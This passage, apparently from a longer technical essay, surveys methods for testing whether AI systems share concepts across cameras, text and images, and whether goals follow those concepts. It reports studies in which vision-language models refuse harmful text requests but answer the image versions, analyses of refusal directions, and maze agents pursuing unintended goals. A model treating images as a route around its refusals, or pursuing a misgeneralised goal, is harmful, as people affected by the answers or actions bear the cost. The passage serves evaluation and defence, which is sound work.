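Darkness changes the input even when the sensor stays the same. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared the crash records of cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with the system had about 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting. An average over all conditions can therefore hide one in which a safeguard gives little or no protection. Crash records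 can't show whether the system failed to detect people or detected them too late.

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works in darkness but has its own sensor shifts. Many units scan the scene in horizontal lines, and a replacement unit may have fewer lines. At 40 m, a standing person 1.8 m tall covers about 2.6 degrees from head to foot. A unit with lines 0.4 degrees apart puts about six lines on that person, and one with lines 1.3 degrees apart puts about two. Someone lying down, 0.3 m high, covers only about 0.4 degrees, so the coarser unit will often put no line on them, and no detector can then find them in the scan. The tester can calculate the distance at which this starts to happen before collecting any data, and the company can limit the robot's speed so that it can stop within that distance.

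Where the new unit does provide enough points, the tester still needs matched recordings, because recordings from different lidar units often differ in more than the sensor. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, found that systems trained to detect cars in German lidar recordings did much worse on American ones. The equipment differed, but the main cause was that American cars are larger, and a simple correction for average size removed much of the loss. A company that compares an old lidar at one site with a new one at another could similarly blame the sensor for errors caused by differences in people's clothing and postures. Mounting both units on one robot, as close together as possible, avoids this problem.

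## Checking whether one internal representation serves every input

Suppose the robot passes the recognition test and finds the same workers in colour and thermal images. Both kinds of image might activate a single internal signal for "person", which then triggers the brakes. Or training might have produced two detectors, one for each kind of image, each with its own link to the brakes. In the second case, if engineers use new colour images to teach the robot to recognise workers lying on the ground, the thermal detector may still miss them.

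Behavioural tests can't always distinguish the two. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies that found models can behave alike even when their internal representations don't match.

Separate detectors can satisfy the stability condition, which requires only matching answers. They may even help when both cameras run together, since one detector can work when the other fails. A shared representation spreads errors as well as corrections. If the shared concept is "orange vest", the robot will miss a worker who isn't wearing one, whichever camera it uses. Checking for a shared representation is useful because a test covers only a tiny share of the scenes the robot will meet. If one representation serves both cameras, thousands of colour test scenes are also evidence about thermal images. Otherwise, the company has to gather the thermal evidence from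 scratch.

### Training a probe on one input and testing it on another

Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, w · h + b, and classifies the image as "person" if the result is above zero. An engineer fits w and b on colour images with known labels, freezes them, and applies the probe to thermal images. If the probe still separates scenes with people from scenes without them, the network encodes "person" in much the same way for both kinds of image.

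A probe can fail this test even when the encoding is nearly the same. Suppose that scenes with a person score +1 and empty scenes score −1 in colour images, and that switching to thermal images lowers every score by 1.5. The scores become −0.5 and −2.5, so the probe classifies every scene as empty. But scenes with a person still score higher than empty ones, and moving the threshold from 0 to −1.5 fixes the probe. The engineer should therefore record how well the scores rank the scenes as well as the probe's accuracy. If the ranking fails too, the next step is to train a second probe on thermal images. If the second probe works, the network encodes the information for both cameras, but in different ways.

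Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, ran a transfer test of this kind between styles of picture. They trained linear classifiers on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. On new photographs, the classifier that used DINOv2's representation was right 83.2 per cent of the time, and one that used ResNet, a network trained only on that photograph collection, was right 80.1 per cent of the time. On pencil sketches of the same kinds of object, accuracy fell to 62.2 per cent for DINOv2 and 28.8 per cent for ResNet. A sketch keeps an object's outline but loses its colour, as a thermal image does. Two encoders that perform about equally well on colour images may therefore differ greatly after a switch to a thermal camera.

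A successful probe shows that someone can read "person" from the representation, but not that the robot's goals use that information. The probe may also have found the network's representation of orange vests instead of people.

### Comparing neighbours

A probe tests one concept at a time. To compare whole representations, researchers often use mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. They take n matched pairs, such as images and their captions. For each item i, they list the k most similar items according to representation A, and the k most similar according to representation B. The item's score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

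sᵢ = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The overall score is the average over all items. It is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both representations. If the representations are unrelated, the expected score is k/(n − 1).

In this invented example, the robot has seen six scenes with each camera, and k is 2.

| Scene | Nearest two in colour | Nearest two in thermal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: worker standing | B, C | B, C | 1 |
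| B: worker walking | A, C | A, C | 1 |
| C: worker in freezer suit, lying down | A, B | D, E | 0 |
| D: carton | E, F | E, F | 1 |
| E: crate | D, F | D, F | 1 |
| F: pallet | D, E | D, E | 1 |

The average is 5/6, or 0.83, about twice the 0.4 expected by chance, but this does not show that the two cameras share a representation. The thermal representation places the worker in the freezer suit among the goods, and this is the scene in which the robot is most likely to hurt someone.

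### Finding features and changing them

Networks usually spread a concept over many numbers and use each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. In the basic version that Olson and colleagues describe, it turns the representation h into a much longer list z, most of which is zero, and then rebuilds h from z:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

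ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ|zᵢ|, so the autoencoder must rebuild h accurately using few entries of z. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction in the original representation. Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If the same feature responds to colour images of people, thermal images of people and sentences about people, it is a candidate for a shared concept, similar to the concept cells in human brains.

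Steering tests whether such a feature affects behaviour. An engineer adds a multiple of the feature's direction to h while the network runs and observes what changes. For the robot, the engineer could find the "person" direction from sentences, then add it while the thermal camera shows an empty aisle. If the robot brakes, the direction that represents people in text can also stop it when it is using its camera.

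In the reverse test, the engineer removes the direction while a worker is in view. If the robot still brakes, some other part of the network also carries the information. The engineer should run both tests in simulation and repeat them with a random direction of the same size as a control, since any large enough disturbance might stop the robot, whatever it represents. Similar methods can show whether a model has the same boundary between requests it accepts and requests it refuses for both text and images, though that concerns goals more than concepts.

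### Why representations might converge

Two hypotheses suggest that a capable network will develop shared concepts without anyone designing them. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* in 2021. It claims that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that is relevant far away from it. For example, collisions in a box of gas soon wipe out all traces of where each particle started, but the total energy, the volume and the number of particles stay the same. The hypothesis also claims that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that many different kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same ones. If all three claims hold, a network that learns to predict what happens in the yard will probably acquire a concept of a person close to the human one.

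*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns part of this idea into a theorem. A latent variable is something that a model infers rather than observes. A latent variable Λ mediates between two images of one scene, such as a colour image and a thermal image, if the images are independent given the value of Λ. A latent variable Λ′ is redundant if either image alone is enough to work it out. The theorem is that if Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. This holds because Λ must contain all the information that the two images share, and a redundant variable is part of that information.

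Whether a person is in view is roughly redundant, because either image usually shows it. Any latent variable that mediates between the two images, meaning it fully accounts for what they share, must therefore contain the answer, however strange the model's other concepts are. The "fragile" label isn't redundant, because the thermal camera can't detect it, so the theorem gives no guarantee about it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that a mediating latent variable is guaranteed to translate into every rival model with the same predictions only if it is also redundant. They call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

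The theorem also holds approximately, but the error is measured as average uncertainty, which is a weakness for safety. Suppose the thermal image settles whether a person is present in 99 per cent of scenes and leaves a 50 per cent chance in the rest. The average uncertainty is only 0.01 bits, so "person" counts as almost perfectly redundant, even though the uncertain 1 per cent could include every scene with a worker in a freezer suit.

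The second hypothesis comes from experiments on trained networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, and even different modalities, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Images and text are both effects of the same events, so a network that models either well enough will also model the events. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence to increase with scale. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that performs many tasks. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Larger models also have a stronger bias towards simple solutions, which narrows the range of representations further.

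"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. It also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image and its caption, it measured how many of the 10 nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The paper also cites research in which a single linear map between a vision model and a language model let the pair answer questions about images. A company could try to connect a new thermal encoder to its old software in the same way, by training only the connection.

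Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, became less aligned with language models after further training to classify images. Adapting an encoder to one narrow task can therefore undo some of the convergence. They add that differences between sensors may limit convergence, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

### What the tests of 2026 found

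Koepke and colleagues argue that 1,024 pairs are too few to test the hypothesis. In such a small set, an item may have the same neighbours in two models because nothing more similar is available. The invented table has the same problem. Scene C is a thermal neighbour of the standing worker only because there is no third warm worker. In a larger set, the neighbours could reasonably differ. An image model might pair a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model pairs its caption with one about the same make of car.

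When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million pairs, overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10. Pairs of models that shared a modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so the drop isn't just an effect of having more items to choose from. When the researchers set k to 1 per cent of the set size, the overlap between image and text stayed stable. They conclude that the modalities share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Text with audio and text with video showed a similar pattern.

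They also tested newer language models in the original setup. Models that did better on reasoning benchmarks no longer aligned better with vision, but the trend partly continued when the researchers ranked models by how well they predicted ordinary text.

Short captions could explain some of the disagreement, because they leave out much of the image. Koepke and colleagues therefore had a model write captions of up to 500 words. Alignment improved but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. With the longer captions, image and text models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models, on a measure that ranks all pairs of items by distance. Within a single class, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77 to 85 per cent, so the models don't simply agree on broad categories and disagree on detail.

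Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks can score as similar even when they are unrelated. One cause is width, the number of values in each representation. If two unrelated, standardised representations have d₁ and d₂ values, the expected sum of their squared covariances over n items is d₁d₂/(n − 1), which grows with width instead of staying near zero. The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 scores, any of which could be high by chance.

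To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so they no longer match their images, then search all the layers again for the best score. Repeating this many times shows what scores unrelated data can produce. They set τ to the score that shuffled data exceed about 5 per cent of the time, then rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. With τ at 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20. An engineer who compares the robot's colour and thermal representations should make the same correction.

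After the correction, much of the apparent convergence disappeared from measures of overall similarity. For one common measure, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the set, so the remaining agreement is still about broad categories.

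*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates two questions that earlier comparisons had mixed: whether agreement is local or global, and whether it concerns relations or distances. Its global counterpart to neighbour overlap links all the items in each representation into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that the two trees share. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this overlap also rose with model capability after the correction, so relational agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

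You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed:

weight = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

D_A and D_B are the link's rescaled lengths in the two representations, and τ now sets the strictness. With τ at 0.01, a difference of 1 per cent reduces the weight to 0.37. At this setting, only 5.8 per cent of the neighbour alignment and 5.5 per cent of the tree alignment remained. Such a strict rule was bound to lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The advantage of more capable models also shrank as the rule became stricter, which is better evidence. These experiments used the same 1,024 pairs as the original study, so Koepke and colleagues' objection to small sets applies to them too.

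The robot's braking rule has a fixed threshold, so distances matter. If thermal images place workers closer to the threshold than colour images do, the robot may fail to brake even though every worker still has the right neighbours. Perfect neighbour overlap wouldn't guarantee safety, because rotating a whole representation leaves all the neighbours the same but would make a readout with fixed weights measure along the wrong direction.

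### Evidence from individual features

Each of these scores covers thousands of items at once, and most compare separately trained networks. Feature studies can show how a single network handles one concept in several forms.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes experiments on models ranging from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. One feature responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters, and to the lines of code that draw a cartoon face's eyes. The researchers had removed any code comments that might identify the drawing. Other features did the same for mouths, noses and ears. All these inputs are text, so the experiments show that different notations can share features, but they don't show whether text and camera images do.

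The features depended heavily on what came earlier in the text. An @ sign activated the eye feature only after lines that suggested the top of a head. In the code for a person's drawing of a dog, the nose came before the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. This didn't change how the drawing looked, because the shapes don't overlap, so the feature depended on the order of the code as well as on what was drawn. In another drawing, when they moved the mouth and tail away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar, which is a small example of shifted reference.

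Steering gave stronger evidence that the model uses some of the same features for drawings in code and in keyboard characters. Reducing a feature linked to producing the word "smile" made the model draw a frowning face in both. Features linked to producing a concept worked better for steering than features that recognise it, so the network may still use a concept even if steering a recognition feature for it has no effect. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

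Olson and colleagues looked for shared features in LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model. They asked it to define something, such as a clock, and recorded which features were most active. They then showed it a picture of the same kind of object and asked for a description. The two sets of features overlapped for nearly every class they examined, a result they describe as qualitative. But they recorded the features for the picture as the model wrote its description, so the overlap may come partly from writing about clocks in both cases. A tester could rule this out by recording the features before the model begins to write.

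Other evidence points to separate encodings. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, studied CLIP and three similar models, all of which place images and captions in a common space. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the images and another on the captions. For each of 65 everyday object categories, they compared the directions of the image feature and the caption feature that best identified it. The average cosine distance was 0.511, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Directions from two autoencoders trained on the same modality were closer together, so differences between training runs don't explain the whole distance.

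A distance of 0.511 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. A readout aligned with the image direction would give a text feature only 0.489 of the signal it gives an image feature of the same strength. If the robot braked when this signal reached 0.6, it would brake for a worker it saw at strength 1 but not for a worker mentioned in the dispatcher's message and represented at the same strength.

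Different directions also help explain the representation gap, the distance between a model's internal representations of the same content in two modalities. (Many researchers call it the modality gap, a term that can also mean a difference in performance.) Lee and colleagues write an image's representation as x = Σzᵢφᵢ and its caption's as y = Σzᵢψᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of concept i, and φᵢ and ψᵢ are its directions in images and in text. The average difference between x and y is then Σ E[zᵢ](φᵢ − ψᵢ), which would be zero if every concept had the same direction in both modalities. A gap therefore implies that some concepts have different directions, but it doesn't identify which ones. A small gap doesn't prove that "person" has the same direction in both, because the image-text differences of individual concepts can cancel out in the sum.

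When a single autoencoder handles both images and text, it often learns a separate feature for the same concept in each modality. Lee and colleagues attribute this split to the concept having a different direction in each modality, which two features can reconstruct most accurately. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the split is partly an artefact of the autoencoder. They prove that if matching images and captions are aligned, any fully split set of features has an alternative with better-aligned codes. However, the proof adds a feature for every image-caption pair in the data, so the alternative set need not consist of general concepts such as "person".

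Their remedy is to train the autoencoder with an added penalty, Σ√(zᵢ² + wᵢ²), where z and w are the feature lists for a matching image and caption. If both activate the same feature at strength 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. If they activate two separate features at strength 1, it is 2. Adding the penalty produced more shared features and fewer unused ones. But because the penalty rewards the autoencoder for finding shared features, finding them is weak evidence that the original network has them. An engineer who finds a shared "person" feature this way should confirm it by steering the robot's own network.

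### From shared representation to shared reference

Suppose the engineer finds a "person" feature that responds to both cameras and to text, and steering it makes the robot brake. The feature may still refer to the wrong things. All these methods compare representations with each other, but reference depends on C(s), the truth about the scene. The feature could be well aligned across the inputs and still track orange vests instead of people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Without a criterion for what gives a representation its content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation of something real.

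*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations in different modalities share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It points out that Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes each sensor maps events to observations one to one, without losing information. The thermal camera violates this assumption whenever two cartons differ only in their printed labels.

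Average scores can also hide failures, because a high score over thousands of everyday pictures mostly reflects easy distinctions, such as people versus furniture. The robot's safety depends on borderline cases of one concept, such as a worker in a freezer suit who resembles a wrapped carton, or a heating pipe that resembles a worker. The engineer should therefore collect matched pairs of these cases, apply the frozen probe to each group separately, and report the worst group's score as well as the average.

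A convergence theorist has good answers to some of these objections. Partial agreement in present models doesn't refute either hypothesis, because both are about what capable learners tend towards. Gröger and colleagues say that their proposal refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence among models that learn to predict the same environment, though the models' architecture limits that convergence. This case resembles the robot's more than captions and photographs do, since both of the robot's cameras observe the same yard.

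A defender of natural abstractions can also argue that neighbour overlap measures the wrong thing. Under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, one model's variables determine another's concept, but the two models may still arrange their items differently. For example, two representations could disagree about which cars are most similar and still both contain the information needed to tell whether a person is present. This is a strong reply to the low overlap scores, but the robot's readout must still have learned to extract that information from each input, and only a test of the readout can show whether it has.

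Borderline cases of a concept are difficult for the theorist. More varied training might lead a network to distinguish workers in freezer suits from cartons, but only if some training task depends on the difference. If no such worker appears in the data, treating the two alike does not increase the training loss, and greater scale alone creates no pressure to separate them. "Damage" is harder still, because it depends partly on ownership and permission, which neither camera can show. The concept is therefore not redundant across the two images, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that a network trained on them will learn it.

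## Testing whether goals and priorities follow the concept

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the worker being behind the blue container, whichever camera it uses. It waits when using the colour camera but drives on when using the thermal camera. Recognition hasn't changed, so either recognising the worker didn't activate the goal or the goal's weight changed. A tester can't distinguish these failures from missed recognition by watching the robot's movements alone, and so needs experiments that vary what the robot recognises separately from what is at stake.

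### Separating properties that always went together

The agent described earlier that kept collecting keys it didn't need is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new environment. In 2022 Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they replaced it with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent usually went to the gem. The target had always been both yellow and a line during training, so no one could tell from the rewards which property the agent was following.

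Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in a smaller maze, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. They first removed a difference in how visible the objects were. The original software shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for gems could therefore have been a failure to see the line.

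They also measured ability separately from preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96, so a long run meant the agent had lost its skill, not that it had a different goal. An agent heading for one object accidentally stepped on an invisible second object about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted reaching one object first in 80 per cent of runs as a full preference.

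Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the mazes it trains on. Against textured backgrounds, most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. On a plain black background, the results for the red line became similar to those for the green line. Changing only the seed could therefore reverse an agent's preference, though this was not clear in the original test, which used a red line and textured backgrounds.

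The way the agents receive colour probably explains their choices. A picture reaches them as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line in the green grid will also find a green line there. An agent that relied on the red grid will go to the gem instead. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and a red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour or shape was therefore an arbitrary choice of grid, but some agents didn't fit this explanation. One preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem.

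These agents are tiny, but the same method applies to the robot. If every worker in the training pictures wore an orange vest, a tester can show the robot a worker without a vest and a vest on a hook. The tester should repeat this after every retraining, because the retrained network may rely on a different property. The maze agents failed because the reference of their goal concept shifted. To study priorities, a tester has to keep the facts the agent recognises the same and vary how much depends on them.

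### Moral dilemmas in text and pictures

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses Moral Dilemma Simulation, software that generates dilemmas in matching text and pictures. In many of them, someone can save some people only by sacrificing others. The software has 23 dilemmas and can switch three features of each one on or off: whether the harm involves direct physical force, whether the harm is the means of saving people or a side effect, and whether the decision-maker benefits. This gives eight versions of each dilemma, or 184 tasks in total.

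The researchers produced 84,240 samples from these tasks. In 2,105 of them, only the numbers of lives saved and sacrificed vary. Another 71,895 vary one feature of the characters at a time, such as age or profession, and 10,240 vary several features and the numbers together.

Each model answered yes or no under three conditions. In the text condition, it read a short description. In the image condition, it saw a scene drawn in the style of a video game, with the description written inside the picture. In the caption condition, it first described the picture and copied out the writing, then answered from that text alone. A difference between the text and caption answers would suggest that the extra detail in the caption affects the answer, while a difference between the caption and image answers would suggest that the picture itself has an effect.

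To check that the models could read the images, Yang and colleagues compared each model's copy of the text with the original. They report that all six models exceeded 95 per cent similarity, but GPT-4o-mini averages 91.8 per cent in their table. On the samples that vary several features, GPT-4o-mini scored 67.3 per cent and Llama 3.2 90B scored 84.4. Refusals to copy count as failures, so these scores may understate how well the models read. On the samples that vary only the numbers of lives, every model scored at least 95 per cent, and Llama scored 99.

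In text, Llama's probability of acting was about 0.1 when acting would save one life for every ten lost, and about 0.6 when it would save ten for every one lost. In images, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the ratio. The caption results were mostly close to the text results. LLaVA 1.6 34B rarely chose to act in text but nearly always did in images, regardless of the numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained sensitive to the numbers in text, captions and images.

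Pictures also weakened some models' reluctance to act when the decision-maker would benefit. For LLaVA, such a benefit multiplied the odds of acting by about 0.84 in text and 1.58 in images (log odds changes of −0.17 and +0.46). Llama shifted in the same direction when harming someone was the means of saving others, which multiplied its odds of acting by about 0.66 in text and 1.06 in images.

### What the flat curve means

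Yang and colleagues conclude that pictures activate fast, intuition-like processing, which overrides the more deliberate reasoning that text produces. The evidence that behaviour changes is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The final answer is only yes or no in every condition, so the text condition doesn't show any deliberation either. The caption condition does include some, because the model is told to describe the consequences and the moral conflict before deciding. Its advantage over the image condition might therefore come from writing about the dilemma first. A tester could check this by having the model write the same description while it still has the picture.

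Each picture also includes a written description, which ensures that the image contains the facts but means that the experiment partly compares typed words with words in a picture. A robot in a yard would see workers and cartons without a printed explanation. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

Llama's flat curve might be a recognition failure. A model that can copy "ten people" correctly may still not use that number when it decides. To check, the tester could ask how many people each choice would save or sacrifice, then ask for the decision. If the model answers correctly but its choice still doesn't vary with the number, the problem is in how it uses the number.

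In text, the models strongly favoured humans over animals and the young over the old, and tended to favour women over men and the poor over the rich. In images, nearly all of these preferences shrank towards zero, which Yang and colleagues treat as a loss of values. A company would want its robot to keep preferring people to animals, but it would probably not want the robot to protect a worker more or less according to wealth or sex. The tester therefore has to decide which priorities are right before treating a change as damage, just as a tester of recognition has to know who is in the yard.

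When several features varied together, the characters' features accounted for 58 per cent of the measured influence on Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions with captions and 95 per cent with images. This increase does not necessarily contradict the shrinking preferences, because the features' share of the total can rise even when their influence falls. For example, if their influence fell by half, from 58 units to 29, and all other influences fell from 42 units to 1.5, their share would rise to 95 per cent.

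### Requests that models refuse in text but answer with an image

Refusing harmful requests is a simpler goal to test, because the tester only has to check whether the model refuses. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 972 matched pairs of harmful requests, each with one version in text only and one combining text with an image. This gives a more direct comparison than ASIMOV-2.0, whose text and video items were not matched. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

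| Model | Text only | Text and image | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 42 | 1 | 41 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82 | 50 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 76 | 49 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 57 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69 | 47 | 22 |

The average fall for the four open models, the first four in the table, was 31.6 points. Zhang and colleagues then looked inside these models to find out whether images disable the refusal mechanism or fail to activate it. They took the average representation of harmful text requests that a model had refused and subtracted the average for harmless ones. This gave a direction, d, along which harmful requests differ from harmless ones. They then pushed the representations of 20 harmless image requests along d until the model refused to answer, and took the median distance as the threshold τ. For an image request x, the position relative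 to the threshold is

δ(x) = d · (e(x) − μ) − τ

where e(x) is the request's representation and μ is the average for harmless image requests. A positive δ puts the request inside the refusal region. For Qwen2.5-VL, 92 per cent of the harmful text requests were inside the region defined for text, but only 43 per cent of the image versions were inside the region defined for images. For LLaVA, the figures were 32 per cent and zero.

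To test whether the mechanism still worked with images, the researchers pushed 50 harmless image requests per model a distance τ along d. The models then refused between 68 and 92 per cent of them. They refused at most 8 per cent after an equally large push in the opposite direction, and at most 18 per cent after one at right angles to d. Refusal therefore depended on the direction of the push and not just on its size. This is good evidence that the later part of the mechanism still works with images, and that harmful image requests often fail to reach it.

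It doesn't show why they fail to reach it. If the direction d represents "this request is harmful", the models have failed to recognise the harm. If it represents "refuse", they may have recognised the harm without the goal responding. Pushing a request along d would cause refusals in either case. Similarly, an engineer who injects a strong "person" signal and sees the robot brake has shown that the brakes respond to the signal, but not why the thermal image failed to produce it.

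### Whether the models recognised the harm

Zhang and colleagues argue that recognition was not the problem. Two other models judged that 97 and 98 per cent of the harmful pairs had the same intent, although their instructions describe the judges as comparing only the written parts. GPT-5.4-mini also classified the answers the four open models gave instead of refusing, and on average 92 per cent at least partly addressed the original request.

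This shows that the models usually understood what the user wanted, but not that they recognised it as harmful. To check whether a model recognised the harm, a tester could show it the same input in a new conversation and ask whether fulfilling the request could hurt anyone. If the model answers yes but still fulfils the request when asked to, the goal of avoiding harm was probably not triggered. If it answers no, it missed the harm.

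*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating these failures. It studies requests that are harmless as worded and become dangerous only when combined with the picture. In a pilot test, a model responded safely 98.3 per cent of the time when the text stated the danger and 53.3 per cent when only the picture revealed it.

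The researchers then read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. Of these, 37 per cent showed no sign that the model had noticed the dangerous part of the picture. The other 63 per cent dealt with the relevant content but raised no concern about safety. In one of these, the model correctly named a weapon in the picture and then gave the advice the user wanted.

The 37 per cent look like failures to recognise the concept, though a model may recognise something without mentioning it. How to classify the 63 per cent depends on the goal concept. If the concept is "weapon", the model recognised it, but this did not activate the goal. If the concept is "request that could lead to injury", the model may have missed it despite recognising the weapon. Similarly, a robot could detect a person without detecting that the person is trapped. The tester should write down the exact goal concept before classifying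 a failure.

Xiao and colleagues also measured attention, which indicates how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.2 per cent of the attention that went to text, while harmful parts of pictures received only 3.0 per cent of the attention that went to the image. The two figures are hard to compare, because a network usually divides a picture into far more pieces than a short question, but they are consistent with the view that harmful content in a picture has too little influence on whether the model refuses.

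### Reconnecting images to refusal

Zhang and colleagues' repair, MMAligner, retrains a small part of the network so that harmful image requests land just inside the refusal region. For each one, it minimises

0.5 ln(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 max(0, δ)²

The first term is large when the request lies outside the region. The second term grows as the request moves deeper into the region, to discourage pushing a representation so far that it could damage the model's other abilities. With these weights, the sum is smallest when δ is about 1.2. Other terms keep the representations of harmless image requests close to their original positions.

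After training on 200 of the matched pairs, the four open models refused an average of 99.8 per cent of the other 772 harmful image requests. They refused at most 3.3 per cent of a sample of harmless ones, and their average scores on two general tests fell by less than 2 per cent. On a separate collection of everyday situations, the average refusal rate rose from 24 to 75 per cent, so the improvement extended only partly to unfamiliar requests. After further ordinary training, the models' refusal rate on the original test fell to 83 per cent.

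The size of the improvement is less certain than these figures suggest. In the first comparison, LLaVA refused 6 of the 972 image requests (0.62 per cent). The test of the repair used 772 of the same requests, and the unrepaired LLaVA refused 196 of them (25.39 per cent), so the conditions or the scoring must have differed. The scoring instructions also count an answer as a refusal if it only describes the picture. LLaVA-NeXT gives such answers in some of the published examples after the repair. These answers are harmless, but they don't show that the model declined because it recognised the harm.

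Xiao and colleagues leave the network unchanged and add a direction to its representations while it runs. They start from the average difference between the model's representations of harmful text requests, which it refuses, and of dangerous combinations of text and picture, which it answers. They add this difference just before the layers most involved in refusal, at a point where it raises the model's tendency to refuse much more for dangerous inputs than for harmless ones. They then adjust the direction to further reduce its effect on harmless inputs.

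On SIUO, a test in which neither the text nor the picture is dangerous by itself, unsafe answers fell from 46.7 to 19.8 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 68.9 to 23.4 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38 to 70 per cent for Qwen and from 34 to 61 per cent for Gemma, so the models weren't simply refusing more. Unsafe answers fell even further on another test, VLSBench, but 300 of the training examples came from it.

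Adding the direction also made the models attend more to dangerous parts of the picture. This suggests that it works partly by improving recognition, not only by making refusal easier. It relies on the model already refusing the same danger in text, so it can't supply a goal that the model never had.

### When text changes more verdicts than images do

Images caused the failures in the studies discussed so far, but Liu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (January 2026) that text can cause more. They asked 23 vision-language models to judge whether the behaviour in an image and its description was morally acceptable, then tried to change each verdict without changing the moral facts of the case. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, as a simple average over the study's three groups of moral topics.

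| What the researchers changed | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Added a misleading argument to the prompt | 43% |
| Wrote the opening words of the model's answer | 63% |
| Had the user disagree, up to five times | 59% |
| Wrote a misleading argument inside the image | 25% |
| Added a symbol such as a tick or cross to the image | 13% |

The fairest comparison is between misleading arguments typed in the prompt and those written in the image, because the two had similar content. The typed arguments changed 43 per cent of verdicts, and those in images changed 25 per cent. However, a model may also keep its verdict because it can't read the argument in the image. LLaVA 1.5 7B changed only 3 to 5 per cent of its verdicts in response to writing in images, and Liu and colleagues attribute such results in older models to poor visual perception.

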